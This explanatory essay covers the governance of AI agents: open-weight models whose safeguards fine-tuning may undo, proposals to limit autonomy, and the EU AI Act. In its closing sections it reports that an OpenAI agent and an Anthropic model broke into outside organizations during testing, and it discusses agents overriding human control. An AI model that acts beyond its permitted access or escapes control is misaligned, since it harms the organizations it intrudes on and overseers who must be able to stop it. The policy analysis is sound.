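Limits are hard to keep in place partly because several companies share responsibility for one agent. Most agents in the Index run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, inside another company's scaffold, with settings chosen by the customer. Seven of the 13 office platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandbox. HubSpot requires human approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. The platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model, so each may assume the other has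 dealt with the danger.

### What a download leaves behind

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, suspend accounts and quickly tighten safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without those controls. The copy keeps only the limits that are in the weights. Its operator chooses the tools and any sandbox, and can retrain the model.

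Moonshot tried to include such a limit in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. The reduction may not last, because K3.1 Pro has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Much of the underlying knowledge is probably still there, and fine-tuning might restore the ability, just as it overcame the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues attacked.

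The best open-weight models trail publicly available closed models by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open models' scores on December 3 and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached them. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of the open model K3.1 Pro 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day each day until a better open model appears, and K3.1 Pro's was only 64 days when its weights were released. Using a different index, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both comparisons leave out models that companies keep private, so the gap to the strongest systems is probably larger.

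A general capability score doesn't show when an open model will match a closed one at a particular dangerous skill. Still, if a developer blocks such a skill only in its hosted products, a similar model without the block may be available within months. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the skill would exploit.

Hardware is another obstacle, at least for small users. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Most firms would have to rent machines from a hosting company. The host could set its own limits, though customers could look for a host with fewer. A bank's daily payment cap also applies, whichever model sent the order.

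### Who should set the limits?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building agents that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It places these agents at the top of five levels, ranked by how much control people give up. At the bottom level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The paper's best argument is that fully autonomous agents could override human control, including controls meant for failures that nobody predicted. It favors semi-autonomous agents, which keep some human control and most of the benefits.

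The proposal's effect depends on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. Coding agents routinely write and run new programs, which is how the paper's table describes the top level, but an agent in a sandbox still has constraints. If the phrase exempts sandboxed agents, the proposal requires an enforced limit around every coding agent, which many developers already accept in principle. Otherwise, it would ban coding agents, one of the industry's main products.

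Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would allow agents but limit how long they act without a person. Many rules use the amount of computation used in training as a sign of danger. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, over the threshold.

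Osogami objects that measures of training computation leave out the ability agents gain while running, by searching through plans and retrying, which is much of their ability. Measuring computation at run time doesn't solve the problem, because many copies can work in parallel and one run can reuse the results of another. Osogami proposes counting actions instead. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could treat *T* actions as low-risk and allow agents to take that many in a row. The developer knows which actions an agent can take and can log each one. This is much easier than assessing the state of the world, as an impact penalty like Turner's requires.

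The weakness of counting is that it treats very different actions as equal. The office agent can delete the archive in one action, and a shell command that starts a script of 1,000 operations also counts as one. Counting makes more sense for preventing human extinction, Osogami's main concern, than for protecting a firm's files, because extinction would probably take a long plan. But establishing "very low risk" would take a lot of testing. Showing that a sequence has less than a one in a million chance of disaster would take about three million runs without a disaster, and regulators would have to repeat the tests for longer sequences.

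Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that governments should for now focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than prescribe particular forms of oversight, such as approval of every action. The evidence on approval prompts supports this. A fixed rule could also lock in a poor method while better ones are still being developed. But Anthropic sells agents, and its argument against one kind of rule doesn't show that oversight should be left to developers. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the blank fields in their Index that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that governments may need to require it.

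One objection to any strict rule is that users will switch to a less restricted product. Competitors gain from offering agents that ask fewer questions, and users can switch to open-weight models even if every hosted service adopts the same limits. OpenClaw became popular although it has no sandbox by default.

If enough users switch to an unrestricted product, they cancel the benefit of strict limits. Suppose the limits cut a product's expected harm by 90%, and the unrestricted alternative does three times as much harm as the original product. Total harm then rises only if more than about 31% of users leave. Nobody seems to have measured how many would. Limits also don't always inconvenience users. Claude Code's sandbox removed most of the permission prompts, so its users have a reason to keep it on. For limits that do slow users down, a law that applies to all sellers at least prevents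 the strictest one from losing customers to its rivals.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The model inside an agent may fall under the rules for general-purpose models, while the rules for the finished agent depend on what it is used for.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the large-scale risks include loss of control and offensive hacking. Developers can decide how to reduce these risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detailed advice. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026).

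The Act's requirements for the design of finished systems are more specific, but they cover only uses it classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that pays invoices probably wouldn't. The rules don't take effect until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Until then, the firm's manager can turn off payment approvals without breaking the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and can probably do so afterward too.

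The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Its first test concerns break-ins that summer, when an OpenAI agent got into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three other organizations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

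The companies may have a defense, because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the break-ins. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

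The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is certainly acting outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data, and an accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well. It may also matter whether a developer's staff were already using the model for their daily work, since that could mean it was in service.

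If the exclusion covers these tests, the Act will have little force at a particularly dangerous stage, when developers test new models with some safeguards turned off. Other laws, including those against computer intrusion, would still apply. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected a decision on formal proceedings that month or in January.
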